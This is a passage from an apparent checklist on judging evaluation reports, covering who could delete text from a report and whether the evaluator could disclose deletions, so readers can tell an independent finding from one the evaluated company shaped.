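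2. **Who could delete text?** A right to correct errors is harmless. A right to remove secrets is reasonable if the contract defines them and someone independent checks each deletion. If the company could edit the conclusion or veto the whole report, treat a favorable result as a joint statement, even if the evaluator says that nothing changed.

3. **Could the evaluator say that something was deleted?** If it could, and it reports no deletions, the silence is informative. If it reports many, ask whether the conclusion depends on them and which official has read the full version. An evaluator who had no right to mention deletions may have written an honest report, but a reader can't distinguish it from one that the company has emptied of bad news.
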